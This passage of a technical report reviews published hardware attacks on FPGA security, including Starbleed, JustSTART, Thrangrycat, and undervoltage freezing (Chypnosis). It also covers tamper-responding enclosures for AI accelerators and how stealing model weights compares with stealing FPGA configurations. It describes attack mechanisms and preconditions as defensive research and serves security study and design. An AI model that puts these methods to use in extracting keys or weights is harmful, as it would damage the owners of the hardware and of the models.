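An attacker needed the encrypted bitstream and access to one of the chip's configuration ports. The key had to be in the chip already, as it is in any working product. The researchers used development boards, a hobbyist-grade microcontroller kit and a PC. The power and electromagnetic attacks on the same generation of chips had also needed measuring equipment.

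Those earlier attacks have one advantage over Starbleed for a thief, because they recover the key, which decrypts every bitstream encrypted with it, including future updates. A thief using Starbleed has to decrypt each new bitstream on a chip that holds the key.

The researchers also argued that some attackers would not need to be near the chip. Many products use a microcontroller to configure the FPGA, and if that microcontroller is on a network, someone who takes control of it can access the configuration port and often the bitstream. But their experiments used directly connected boards. A Xilinx spokesperson told Elinoff (2020), in *Bitstream Breach*, that "close, physical access" was the only proven way to perform the attack, and advised customers to add tamper protection. That was a fair description of the evidence, but it offered little reassurance to customers whose FPGAs could be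 reached through a networked controller.

Xilinx confirmed the flaw on September 25, 2019, the day after the researchers reported it, and agreed that only new silicon could fix it. In its advisory to customers, quoted by The Hacker News (2020), the company likened the attack's complexity to that of known power-analysis attacks and concluded that such attacks "do not weaken their security posture". Anyone with a suitable laboratory could already break the 7-Series, so the company had a point. But Starbleed let people without a laboratory break it too, a large change for a feature meant to stop ordinary copying.

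The trade magazine Electronic Design also said the general press had exaggerated the danger, though it accepted that the attacks were valid. The flaw affects only customers who rely on the encryption, but there may have been many of them. According to *The Unpatchable Silicon*, the 7-Series brought in about 35 percent of Xilinx's revenue in 2018, when the company had roughly half of the FPGA market. The attack also worked on the older Virtex-6, except that it missed two bits in every 32.

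### Why nobody could patch it

The owner of an FPGA can replace the circuit it runs at any time, but not the engine that loads the circuit. Ender, Moradi and Paar point out that nobody can reconfigure the device's security measures.

The researchers could suggest only partial defences for chips already in use. A designer can obfuscate the circuit so that a thief who decrypts it has trouble understanding it. A manufacturer can also add circuitry to the board that cuts the power and wipes a battery-backed key when it detects signs of the attack. But the second defence requires the customer to trust the board, and bitstream encryption is meant to avoid the need to trust anything outside the FPGA.

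The flaw was also visible in Xilinx's public documentation. Chip makers routinely check that a finished design matches its specification, but that check would have missed this flaw because the specification contained it too. The researchers thought a formal model might have caught it. In such a model, engineers state a rule, such as "decrypted data must never reach a readable register", and software searches for any sequence of events that breaks it, so the method depends on someone thinking of the right rule.

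### UltraScale and the problem of settings

Xilinx changed the design for its next two generations of chips, UltraScale and UltraScale+. It moved to AES-GCM, offered RSA signatures, and added a checksum that the chip verifies every eight words during decryption. An altered command should fail a check almost immediately. Ender, Moradi and Paar could not make Starbleed work on these chips in 2020.

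Two years later, researchers including members of the same group succeeded under certain conditions. *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (2022) presents four attacks. Two target the encryption and the new checksum, and one result is a working version of Starbleed. The other two are downgrade attacks on authentication, which get the chip to accept weaker protection than the customer intended.

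All four attacks work only on chips configured outside Xilinx's recommended settings, so customers who followed the recommendations were safe from them. The researchers still considered mistakes likely, because the chips have so many options and misconfiguration is one of the most common security failures.

Insecure settings could come from the manufacturer's software as well as from customers. In June 2024, AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024) disclosed that the company's own design software, Vivado, could produce encrypted bitstreams with insecure settings for some of AMD's largest chips. Anyone who obtained such a bitstream could forge others that a chip with the same key would accept, and in some circumstances could decrypt all or part of it.

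Researchers at F-Secure, a security company, had earlier found a related problem in the Zynq UltraScale+. In its encryption-only start-up mode, the chip did not authenticate the header that specifies where the processor starts running code. As with Starbleed, the chip used information it had not checked. The RSA-authenticated mode, which Xilinx already recommended, was not affected.

### JustSTART: skipping the signature check

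RSA authentication had no publicly known weakness on these chips until *JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) reported one. The team found it by fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a system huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour. Hardware researchers usually need a chip's design files to do this, but the team had only finished chips and public documents. They wrote a tool that generated valid-looking bitstreams, loaded each one and read back the chip's status registers.

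As a trial, the researchers used the tool to search for Starbleed. Running on fifteen 7-Series boards in parallel, it found the flaw again in about 46 hours and 43 million tests. On a single UltraScale+ board, it took about eight days to find the same underlying weakness in bitstreams without RSA protection, although the running checksum still blocked a practical attack.

For the RSA check, the team loaded bitstreams with invalid signatures onto a chip whose fuses required valid ones. In 32,768 tests over 17 hours, the chip twice started a bitstream it should have rejected.

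The flaw arose partly because the chip has no separate buffer to hold a complete design while it checks the signature. A buffer that large would be expensive, so the chip stores the unchecked design in the programmable fabric, where the design will later run. The instruction that begins the check comes from a part of the file that the signature does not cover. An attacker could exploit this to start the stored design without the check.

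The bypass works on all UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs that do not enforce encryption, including those with the fuse meant to make RSA authentication compulsory. The attacker must be able to change the bitstream in the board's memory chip or load one through a configuration port.

JustSTART does not reveal an encrypted design or its key; the team tried to extend the attack to do this and failed. AMD also said it believed bitstreams and AES keys remained confidential, in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2024). However, a malicious design running on the FPGA can leak any data that passes through the chip.

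AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) confirmed the flaw. The remedy is burning a fuse that makes the chip reject unencrypted bitstreams. This helps because the bypass also skips decryption, so an encrypted design would stay scrambled and unusable. AMD adds that customers who don't care about secrecy don't need to take special care of the key.

The fuse fixes the flaw, but the flaw still shows how easily a reasonable choice can turn out badly. A designer whose circuit contains no secrets might sensibly use signatures alone. Ender and colleagues point to a US Defense Department report that recommends only authentication against an attacker who swaps the bitstream, and to a Xilinx application note that discusses signed but unencrypted designs. An FPGA that acts as a server's root of trust could easily be set up this way, because it mainly has to run the right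 circuit, which need not be secret.

Signatures stop Starbleed but not JustSTART. Compulsory encryption stops JustSTART, but attacks like Starbleed may still be possible if it is used alone. Ender and colleagues therefore recommend using the fuses to enforce both signatures and encryption. The company agreed to update its documentation as part of the disclosure.

AMD reported a different kind of design error in July 2025. Some of its largest FPGAs contain several pieces of silicon in one package, and the design treats the links between them as internal wiring. According to AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* (2025), someone who takes the package apart and reaches those links can read the unencrypted configuration. AMD believes a mitigation it describes protects against this. The attack is much harder to carry out than Starbleed,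 but it exploits a similar kind of misplaced trust, here the assumption that nobody would get inside the package.

### The ProASIC3 dispute

Starbleed and JustSTART were accidents, as far as anyone has shown. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods claimed to have found a deliberate flaw in the ProASIC3, an FPGA made by Actel, which Microsemi had bought. The ProASIC3 keeps its configuration in flash memory on the chip, so there is no external bitstream to intercept at power-up.

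The two researchers reported undocumented functions behind the chip's test port and said they had extracted the secret key that unlocked them by measuring the chip. With the key, they could read out the configuration even when encryption was on. They called this a backdoor in a military chip.

Microsemi denied designing any feature that would let someone bypass the customer's security. It acknowledged that its chips had an internal test facility for factory testing and failure analysis, but said this facility was disabled in all shipped devices and nobody could enter it on a customer's programmed chip without the customer's passcode.

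Both sides therefore accepted that privileged test circuitry existed, but they disagreed about whether an outsider could reach it and whether anyone had intended that. In *The Unpatchable Silicon*, Ender, Moradi and Paar later described the finding as a bug that "might be a backdoor". Chip manufacturers ordinarily need test access, so its presence is weak evidence of bad intent. A forgotten test route would expose the same data as a planted one, so the difference matters to the chip's owner mainly when deciding whether to trust the manufacturer's next product.

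### Thrangrycat: when the guard can be rewritten

Cisco introduced its Trust Anchor module in 2013 to ensure that its network equipment runs only genuine Cisco software. In the ASR 1001-X router, the module is built into a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA. The FPGA starts first, supplies the main processor with its initial code and checks the next piece of start-up software. If that software fails the check, the FPGA resets the processor.

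Kataria, Housley and colleagues showed in *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* that nothing checked the FPGA. Its bitstream was stored unprotected in a flash memory chip, and the router's operating system included a tool that updated the bitstream without verifying the new version. Anyone with full administrative control of the operating system could therefore reprogram the FPGA that was supposed to monitor it.

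The team, from the company Red Balloon Security, concentrated on the pins that connect the FPGA to the rest of the router, so they did not have to understand its circuit, which would have been extremely difficult. A Spartan-6 has only a few hundred of these pins. The team stopped the FPGA from resetting the processor by changing 15 bytes of the bitstream and correcting its checksums to match. The same change prevented later updates to the FPGA. Red Balloon named the flaw Thrangrycat.

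Thrangrycat required administrative control of the router, but secure boot exists largely to stop an intruder with that control from keeping it. The intruder is supposed to lose control when the router restarts with clean software, and Thrangrycat prevented that. The attack could also be carried out remotely, because Red Balloon had found a second flaw, in the router's web interface. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) warned that someone with a valid login could use the two flaws together to bypass secure boot remotely and persistently.

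Cisco (2019) described the problem as a failure to check updates properly, promised software fixes and said there was no workaround. SC Media's *‘Thrangrycat’ flaw in millions of Cisco devices could enable ‘Secure Boot’ bypass* (2019) reported 133 affected products. According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, fixing most devices required someone on site to reprogram a low-level hardware component. It also reports that Cisco publicly disputed that the flaw affected its Trust Anchor at all. In a company press release that SC Media quoted, Red Balloon's founder, Ang Cui, said that a patch would reduce the risk but that a true fix required replacing the chip.

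Cui's company sells security for this kind of equipment, so it had an interest in presenting the flaw as serious, but the technical argument is sound. A patch can make the official update tool check signatures, but the Spartan-6 in the router cannot authenticate its own bitstream, so an attacker who finds another way to write to the flash memory can still load a modified bitstream.

The main lesson for an AI server is that the root of trust itself needs to be checked. Kataria and colleagues criticised Cisco's design for never confirming the FPGA's configuration after start-up, and recommended continuous attestation of every component. Even the signed digest on NVIDIA's switch tray would expose a change like Red Balloon's only if someone compared the digest with the correct value.

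### Whether reprogramming helps

FPGA makers often call reconfigurability a security advantage because customers can repair a circuit after delivery. The cases above support that claim for only some parts of the system.

| Case | What the attacker needs | What fails | Remedy for devices in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbleed | Encrypted bitstream and a configuration port | Secrecy and authenticity | Partial defences in the design or on the board |
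| 2022 attacks on UltraScale and UltraScale+ | A chip with settings outside the recommendations | Secrecy or authenticity | Recommended settings |
| JustSTART | Ability to change or load the bitstream | Authenticity | A fuse that enforces encryption |
| Thrangrycat | Administrative control of the router | Secure boot | Reprogramming, with new hardware for a full fix |

A mistake in the customer's circuit or in firmware is the easiest to correct. AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware* describes cryptographic services that failed to check whether the processor requesting them was allowed to use a given area of memory. That check can be added by replacing the firmware, whereas the order in which a 7-Series chip decrypts and verifies its bitstream is fixed in the chip's design.

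Moving decryption into the programmable logic shrinks the part of the chip that nobody can repair. *The Unpatchable Silicon* recommends a scheme in which the chip first loads a small, signed bitstream containing a hardened decryption engine. The engine derives its key from a PUF and decrypts the real design. If the engine turns out to have a flaw, the owner can replace it. Researchers have built this scheme on the Zynq-7000. It still relies on a fixed signature check to keep out a malicious first bitstream, and JustSTART showed on different chips that such a check can be flawed.

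Cisco's experience led Kataria and colleagues to recommend the opposite, a root of trust that verifiably cannot change. Such a root would have stopped Thrangrycat, but an unchangeable loader is also what made Starbleed permanent. The most defensible compromise is a fixed root that ideally only checks a signature before anything else happens, with all other functions open to authenticated updates. A small circuit is easier to verify formally and easier for outsiders to inspect. Ender, Moradi and Paar mention OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, as a step in that direction. Some risk remains, because a flaw in the fixed signature check can't be repaired after the chip leaves the factory.

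### Built-in cryptography gets old

A fixed check can also become unsafe without containing any mistake, because the algorithms in a chip stay the same for its whole life while the methods for attacking them improve. Kataria and colleagues put the working life of network equipment like Cisco's at one to two decades, and FPGAs in other products can last even longer. A server chip installed in 2026 could still be checking signatures with the same algorithm in the 2040s.

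RSA is the main concern on UltraScale chips because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it, which would let an attacker forge signatures on bitstreams. AES with a 256-bit key is much less exposed to that threat. A customer can build newer algorithms into the programmable logic, but they can't verify the first bitstream because the logic starts working only after the chip has accepted it. The chip can verify that bitstream only with the methods built into its hardware.

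Replacements for RSA exist, but chip makers can build in only what is available when they design the chip. In August 2024, after a public process of several years, NIST finalised ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. By then, UltraScale chips, whose built-in signature check uses RSA, had been on sale for years.

A newer algorithm could also prove weaker than expected during a chip's lifetime. If it does, a software company can replace it with an update, but the owner of a chip with a fixed signature check may have to replace the chip.

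## Can a chip notice an attack and erase its secrets in time?

Many FPGAs can detect tampering and erase their keys in response. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to such chips stopped the erasure while the secrets stayed in memory. They proposed a fix for the first attack, then found that the fix failed when the chip was cold. A sealed enclosure around the circuit board could detect an attacker before they reach the chip. Such enclosures already protect small cryptographic devices, but AI accelerators are harder to enclose because they run hot and often need repair.

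### How a chip detects tampering and reacts

Attackers often have to disturb a chip to get at its secrets, for example by altering its power supply, changing its temperature, shining a laser at it, or stopping its clock, the regular pulse that keeps its circuits in step. Sensors can detect many of these disturbances. AMD's 7-Series FPGAs have a built-in converter that measures temperature and supply voltage, and Microchip's PolarFire chips also have built-in clock alarms. Customers can build more sensors from the programmable logic. One kind, the ring oscillator, sends a signal around a loop of gates at a speed that depends on voltage and temperature. A change in speed may indicate tampering, such as a laser slightly heating one part of the chip.

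An unusual sensor reading may indicate an attack or just a hot day. Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *NonSense*, point out that the reading doesn't show its cause, so the designer has to decide how large a change should count as an attack. A stricter limit catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Chypothermia*, describe a military drone that flies at different altitudes and in different climates, and would lose its keys mid-mission if cold air set off the alarm. For this reason, they write, most anti-tamper systems do not respond to temperature changes at all.

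Chips usually respond to an alarm by erasing their keys, but even the erasure can leak information. Overwriting a register with zeros changes only the bits that were ones, so the current reveals how many ones there were. Overwriting with random values avoids this. For systems that have to keep running after an alarm, researchers have proposed moving the circuit to a different part of the FPGA so that the attacker no longer knows where to look.

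### Chypnosis: the logic stops but the memory does not

*Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) showed that an attacker can prevent a chip from reacting at all. Rapidly lowering the supply voltage put FPGAs into a state in which the logic stopped working but the memory kept its contents.

Such a state exists because a memory cell needs less voltage to hold a value than logic needs to send signals across the chip. At a voltage between the two, the logic stops, and so does the clock signal that travels through it. The attacker then has unlimited time to read the values still held in memory.

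Freezing the chip also defeats masking, the randomised calculation described earlier. A masked circuit might split each bit of a key into three shares whose sum is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. It could store a 1 as 0, 1, 0 at one moment and 1, 1, 1 at the next. While the shares keep changing, repeated measurements of any one share reveal nothing about the key. The shares stay the same in a frozen chip, so an attacker can read all three and add them up to get the bit.

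The researchers tested three 28-nanometre chips: AMD's Artix-7 and Kintex-7, and Microchip's PolarFire SoC. They assumed an attacker who has the device, can modify the power circuitry on its board, and has a similar device to practise on. The attacker does not need to control the clock or know how the sensors work. Reading the frozen data requires either standard radio-frequency instruments or a laser microscope, which laboratories rent out for a few hundred dollars an hour.

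On the AMD chips, the attack got past the sensors in every trial. In some designs the sensor detected that the clock had stopped, but the circuit that should have erased the key needed another clock pulse to do so, and none came. When the attack succeeded on the PolarFire, the chip's built-in alarms left no record of it, though the success rate varied with the chip's settings. Those alarms did go off when the voltage fell more slowly.

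The team recovered little data. With a laser technique related to the optical probing described earlier, they could tell whether a single register held a 0 or a 1. With impedance analysis, which sends radio-frequency signals into the power supply and measures the response, they recovered one byte of an AES key from a masked encryption circuit used in OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust. They argue that an attacker could get the remaining bytes by repeating the process. This is reasonable because a frozen chip holds its data indefinitely, but they did not demonstrate it.

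They also attacked OpenTitan's alert handler, the component that collects alarms and orders a reaction. The alert handler did not erase the key, even with its fastest hardware response turned on. This was an FPGA version of OpenTitan that relied on AMD's voltage sensor, so the manufactured OpenTitan chip might behave differently, as might AI accelerators. Mitard and colleagues point out that the sensors built into FPGAs are fixed circuits like those in ordinary chips, but concede that FPGAs may be easier to freeze because of their larger electrical capacitance.

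### The proposed fix and the vendors' response

Mitard and colleagues proposed erasing the key with an asynchronous reset, a signal that clears memory cells without waiting for a clock pulse. They found that these resets still worked on a frozen chip. To keep the erasure from leaking information, their design stores each secret bit in one cell and its opposite in another. The reset sets one cell to 0 and the other to 1, and a random choice made beforehand determines which cell holds the real bit.

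The design stopped the attack on both makers' chips. On a small AES circuit, the complete defence, including the clock sensor, nearly tripled the number of lookup tables, increased power use by 23 percent and lowered the top speed by 23 percent.

The researchers notified AMD, Microchip and the OpenTitan project in June 2025, and both companies published notices that September. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists the Artix-7 and Kintex-7 as affected. As of the version dated December 17, 2025, AMD was still investigating twelve other product lines, including the Spartan-6, Versal chips, Kria modules, Alveo accelerator cards, and most of the UltraScale and UltraScale+ range. AMD says the attack can in general work on any chip without an effective response to a drop in voltage. It recommends a clock monitor with an asynchronous reset, but has not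 confirmed that this works.

Microchip's *Chypnosis* (2025) gives the same advice. It lists the PolarFire SoC as affected and says that research on other families is under way. Microchip considers theft of bitstream keys extremely unlikely because the chip derives them in several steps from a PUF and uses them only during programming, which usually happens somewhere secure. This is a good argument about bitstream keys, but it does not cover the keys and data that a customer's own circuit handles while running, which the researchers targeted.

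### Cold and age

In September 2026, Dana and colleagues, a team that shared several members with the first, got past the recommended fix. They put a reduced version of OpenTitan on a Spartan-7, a 7-Series chip that appears on neither of AMD's lists, and added the fix and a temperature alarm. At room temperature, the chip detected the voltage drop and erased its AES key. But when the researchers cooled the chip within the range the alarm allowed and repeated the voltage drop, the key survived.

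The clock monitor compares delayed copies of the clock signal. Circuits on many modern chips slow down in the cold, so the monitor took longer to detect that the clock had stopped, and by then the chip had frozen. The researchers then woke the chip and read back the key, which was intact. The test showed that the erasure failed, but it did not demonstrate a complete theft.

Extreme cold disabled the clock circuits and clock sensors on all three chips tested, including a 16-nanometre Zynq UltraScale+, even when nobody tampered with the power supply. The data stored on the chips survived.

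Dana and colleagues restored detection in the same test by surrounding the clock monitor with 1,500 ring oscillators that act as heaters. The heaters take up about 4,500 lookup tables and, while on, raise the chip core's power draw from about 30 to 323 milliwatts. The built-in temperature sensor turns them on, so the defence also depends on that sensor. AMD and Microchip acknowledged the report in June 2026.

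Sensors also change with age. Cetin and colleagues ran a Spartan-7 under harsh conditions for 535 hours to imitate long use. A ring oscillator slowed by only 2.6 percent, but the reading from another common sensor, which measures how far a signal travels in a fixed time, fell by 44 percent. By the 36-hour check, the built-in temperature sensor was reading −273.15 °C, or absolute zero, and no alarm had gone off. An alarm set for high temperatures would not respond to a low reading, so the researchers recommend separate checks that each sensor still works. They tested one board and did not measure whether attacks became easier, so the results do not show how quickly a chip in normal use would become less secure.

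### When a sensor shares a chip with the secret

These results suggest that a sensor can fail along with the circuit it protects if both use the same power supply, clock and silicon. But sharing them does not always lead to failure. The asynchronous reset shared a chip and power supply with the rest of the logic, and at room temperature it still worked when that logic had stopped. To protect the secret, detection and erasure must keep working under every condition in which the secret survives. A designer would have to test this across combinations of voltage, temperature and age, and could easily miss one, as the cold test shows.

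A sensor can also miss an attack because the disturbance barely reaches it. Cetin and colleagues cite research in which a voltage disturbance hit one part of a chip and largely spared another, so a sensor close to the target might register nothing unusual. More sensors would help. Similarly, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each AI accelerator so that an attacker cannot succeed by defeating just one. But Cetin and colleagues warn that extra sensors add little protection if they all depend on the same power or clock, and the same applies to security blocks.

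### Sealing the whole board

The Chypnosis attack required modifying the board's power circuitry. An enclosure around the board could detect a break-in and erase the keys before an attacker starts that work.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such enclosures detect a break-in. A thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit continuously measures its electrical properties, which change if someone drills or cuts through it. Other sensors can check for radiation, laser light, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when the device is unplugged. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the design, specifies that losing the battery as well triggers the tamper response. A loss of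 power would therefore cause the erasure that a loss of voltage prevented on the chips in the Chypnosis tests.

Companies have sold enclosures of this kind for decades to protect cryptographic modules, small devices that hold keys for organisations such as banks. The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140, has four levels, and the highest covers tamper-responding enclosures. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified at that level in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

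That record looks better than the FPGAs', but it is harder to interpret. The makers publish little about how their enclosures work, and probably far fewer researchers can experiment on one than on an FPGA board. Petrie and Aarne suspect that keeping the designs secret is part of the protection.

### FlexHEG: an enclosure for AI accelerators

The two reports by Petrie and his co-authors propose similar protection for AI chips, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Its main purpose is to let countries or companies prove they are following agreed rules on AI development, such as a limit on the size of training runs. It could also protect model weights.

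In the 2024 design, each accelerator sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through the secure processor, which can encrypt it and block anything that breaks the rules. Weights could leave only if encrypted so that only other approved devices could read them. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the system wipes its secrets and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by setting many one-time fuses throughout the chip.

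Erasure and disablement serve different goals. To stop a thief, the device has to delete its keys and any readable data, which for an accelerator may include hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Petrie and Aarne add that the owner needs to know about the break-in. They suggest that each accelerator send a regular "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate if the signal stops. Permanent disablement matters more for enforcing rules, because it keeps the owner from removing the secure processor and using the accelerator freely.

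Petrie and colleagues suggest an FPGA as one option for the secure processor, because outsiders could audit its configuration and its regular structure might make hidden changes easier to spot. Both are advantages in a device that rival countries have to trust. But an FPGA would also have the weaknesses described so far, so the enclosure would have to keep attackers away from it.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

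Cryptographic modules produce little heat compared with AI accelerators, which can give off up to 1,200 watts per chip. Heat has to get out through the enclosure without leaving a way in. If it flows straight through a solid wall, the temperature difference between the two sides is

ΔT = P × L / (k × A)

where P is the power, L the thickness of the wall, k the conductivity of the material and A the area. Petrie and colleagues worked this out for a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres behind two centimetres of copper. The chip would be about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the wall, which is tolerable, but most materials conduct heat much less well than copper. Other options are to run cooling pipes through the wall, or to seal a loop of liquid inside and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

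Repairs are a bigger problem for large enclosures. Ideally nobody would ever open one, but accelerators fail often. If each accelerator has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, an enclosure with eight has a 34 percent chance of containing a failed one by the end of the year. With 72, as in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, the chance is more than 97 percent. Owners could include spares, which is easier when accelerators connect through central switches than when they form a grid, as Google's TPUs do. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but a single successful break-in gives access to every accelerator inside.

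When the response is permanent, a false alarm means losing a working device. If 100,000 enclosed accelerators each had a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a false alarm, the owner would lose about 100 annually. An enemy might also set off the alarms on purpose, so Petrie and colleagues require that nobody be able to trigger the response on many devices at once.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with FlexHEG built in would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started work on them. Add-on enclosures could arrive sooner but might be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator.

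### What has been tested

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect models even under physical attack. Published tests of FlexHEG-style protection are far from showing that it can do this. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept in progress, built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, but they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. One detection method they considered uses radio waves inside the enclosure to sense intruding objects, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes.

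In 2024, Petrie and Aarne were unsure whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. By 2025, they thought states probably could, although they could not estimate the cost per device.

BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a conference talk, reports eight attempts at the most drastic reaction, destroying the chip, using small explosive charges on real GPUs. Four shattered or otherwise destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three were ineffective or inconclusive. The speaker concluded that the method is reliable when properly arranged and suitable for immediate use, but eight trials with several different arrangements are weak evidence for that. The trials also tested only the reaction, with no sensor to trigger it and no attacker trying to prevent it.

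## How does stealing model weights differ from stealing an FPGA's configuration?

An attacker who steals an FPGA's configuration usually has the chip in hand, whereas stealing model weights usually means reaching a chip in another company's data centre. The weights can be used almost as soon as they are decrypted, while the FPGA attacker may still have to work out what the stolen circuit does. The weights are also far larger than any FPGA configuration, which makes them harder to copy out, but the key that decrypts them is no larger than an FPGA's decryption key.

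### Who holds the chip

Bitstream encryption has to work even against the product's owner. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2023), a study of an FPGA in the iPhone 7, assumes an attacker who has the device, can run it and can modify its hardware. Such an attacker can also buy more units and ruin a few while practising. Mass-produced units normally share one key, so the attacker needs only one surviving unit.

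AI developers mostly keep their weights in data centres. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, serving the public over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself. On-premises deployment resembles the FPGA case because the customer holds the hardware. In the other four settings, the developer or its cloud provider normally controls the building.

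That control makes laboratory attacks harder on a working accelerator, as it does on an FPGA in service. A thief could remove the accelerator instead, but its memory normally loses the weights soon after it loses power, so the thief would also need a key that survived the removal.

Attackers can still get into a locked building. RAND cites a break-in at a Chicago data facility, the fourth there in two years, in which the attackers incapacitated a guard and stole servers. Employees and maintenance staff may already have access, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

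The developer also has to know where every copy of the weights is, because even strong protection inside an accelerator does nothing for an unencrypted copy on an ordinary disk. RAND warns about backups, files left over from training, and temporary copies that a researcher made and forgot. It gives the example of Uber, where attackers got user data from backups in a less secure part of the company's systems.

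### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and stores each in one byte, which is eight bits. Its size is

10¹² × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits

or one terabyte. An AES key of the strongest standard length has 256 bits, so the weights are about 31 billion times as large as the key:

8 × 10¹² / 256 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰

They are also about 150,000 times as large as the Kintex-7 bitstream in the Starbleed research, which had 53.5 million bits.

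Large size is a strong defence against a slow leak. At Starbleed's rate of 32 bits every 7.9 milliseconds, leaking a terabyte would take about 63 years, while leaking 256 bits would take less than a tenth of a second. These figures only illustrate the effect of size, because Starbleed is not an attack on AI accelerators.

RAND reaches the same conclusion about side channels. Many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights that way, but an attacker could use a side channel to steal the key that decrypts them. RAND says such attacks have become cheap, citing researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

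An ordinary network connection running at one gigabit per second can transfer a terabyte in 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. The large size of model weights therefore helps against network theft only if the developer limits or closely watches outbound data, which a later section covers.

Weights are at least easier to monitor than the methods used to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with these methods, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. A researcher can reveal a method in a brief conversation, but a terabyte of weights is too large to pass on that way.

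All of this protection ends once the thief has a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps from a stolen backup or an intercepted transfer. The thief can keep the file for years while looking for the key, though the developer might dismiss the loss as harmless because the file is unreadable. A 256-bit key is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so it is much easier to copy out than the weights.

Changing the key after a theft doesn't protect the stolen encrypted copy, which the old key still decrypts. The developer can destroy every remaining copy of the old key, but that works only if the thief doesn't already have it. Even if the developer split the model into 1,000 parts with separate keys, the keys would total only 32 kilobytes, too little for their size to hinder theft. Developers therefore have good reason to guard encrypted copies almost as carefully as readable ones.

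### When the weights are readable

An FPGA decrypts its bitstream once per start-up, whereas an accelerator repeatedly moves readable weights between its memory and processor. That repetition could help an attacker who is measuring the chip, but the attacker would still have to recover a trillion values, and other activity on the chip would add noise to the measurements.

The trillion-weight model would also have to be split across at least four accelerators, because each has 256 gigabytes of memory. Someone who read everything in one accelerator's memory would get about a quarter of the model. RAND leaves open whether part of a model would be useful to a thief. But if all four accelerators receive the same decryption key, the key from any one of them is enough to decrypt the whole file.

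How long that key is exposed depends on the server's design. A server might need it only while loading the weights. It could then protect the data in memory with a temporary key that couldn't decrypt a stolen backup.

### What a thief must do with a stolen circuit

A thief who only wants to clone a product can load the decrypted bitstream into another FPGA of the same type. Understanding the design, or making a useful change to it, takes much more work.

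The thief first has to translate the bitstream back into a netlist, a list of connected components. FPGA makers generally keep the details of this translation secret. The netlist is also hard to read, because the design software discards the names, the boundaries between modules and the types of data. A single 16-bit number in the original design may appear in the netlist as 16 separate one-bit stores, with nothing to show that they belong together or in what order.

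Klix and colleagues measured the effort on a commercial product, the iPhone 7. The phone contains a small Lattice FPGA, called Maggie in Apple's firmware, that controls the vibration imitating a button press. The researchers found the FPGA's bitstream in Apple's publicly available firmware and did not have to break any encryption, because this type of FPGA has none.

The netlist had only 5,046 elements, but analysing it took months, much of which went into building tools that did not yet exist. The team eventually reproduced the circuit's calculations in a short program, then needed a signal-processing expert to explain what the calculations were for.

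With the finished tools, Klix and colleagues recovered the function of a similar but smaller design in a few days. That design was open-source, so they could check their answer against the original. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates the speed-up, but it suggests that much of the first effort would not have to be repeated. The researchers informed Apple and Lattice before publishing and, in agreement with both companies, withheld the netlist and the tool that produced it.

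They consider FPGAs much easier to reverse-engineer than ordinary chips. To get a netlist from an ordinary chip, an attacker has to strip it layer by layer and photograph it with expensive equipment. They expect mainly states to attempt this.

Public tools for hardware reverse engineering are still poor. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) surveyed 187 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, 23 of them about FPGAs. They found 30 published artifacts (software, images or data that accompanied a paper) and could reproduce the key results for only seven. Most of the other attempts failed because files or evaluation tools were missing, so those failures don't show that the original results were wrong.

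Karadağ and colleagues also found no publicly available, peer-reviewed academic tool that could recover arbitrary netlists from FPGA bitstreams. Open-source projects can do part of this recovery for certain chip families. Some papers claimed perfect recovery but tested it on very small circuits, in one case a three-bit adder.

These findings describe what an outsider can download and are less informative about a government laboratory. Karadağ and colleagues note that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain checks, and that papers with defence funding or affiliations release artifacts less often than most other papers. A state may well have better tools than the published ones.

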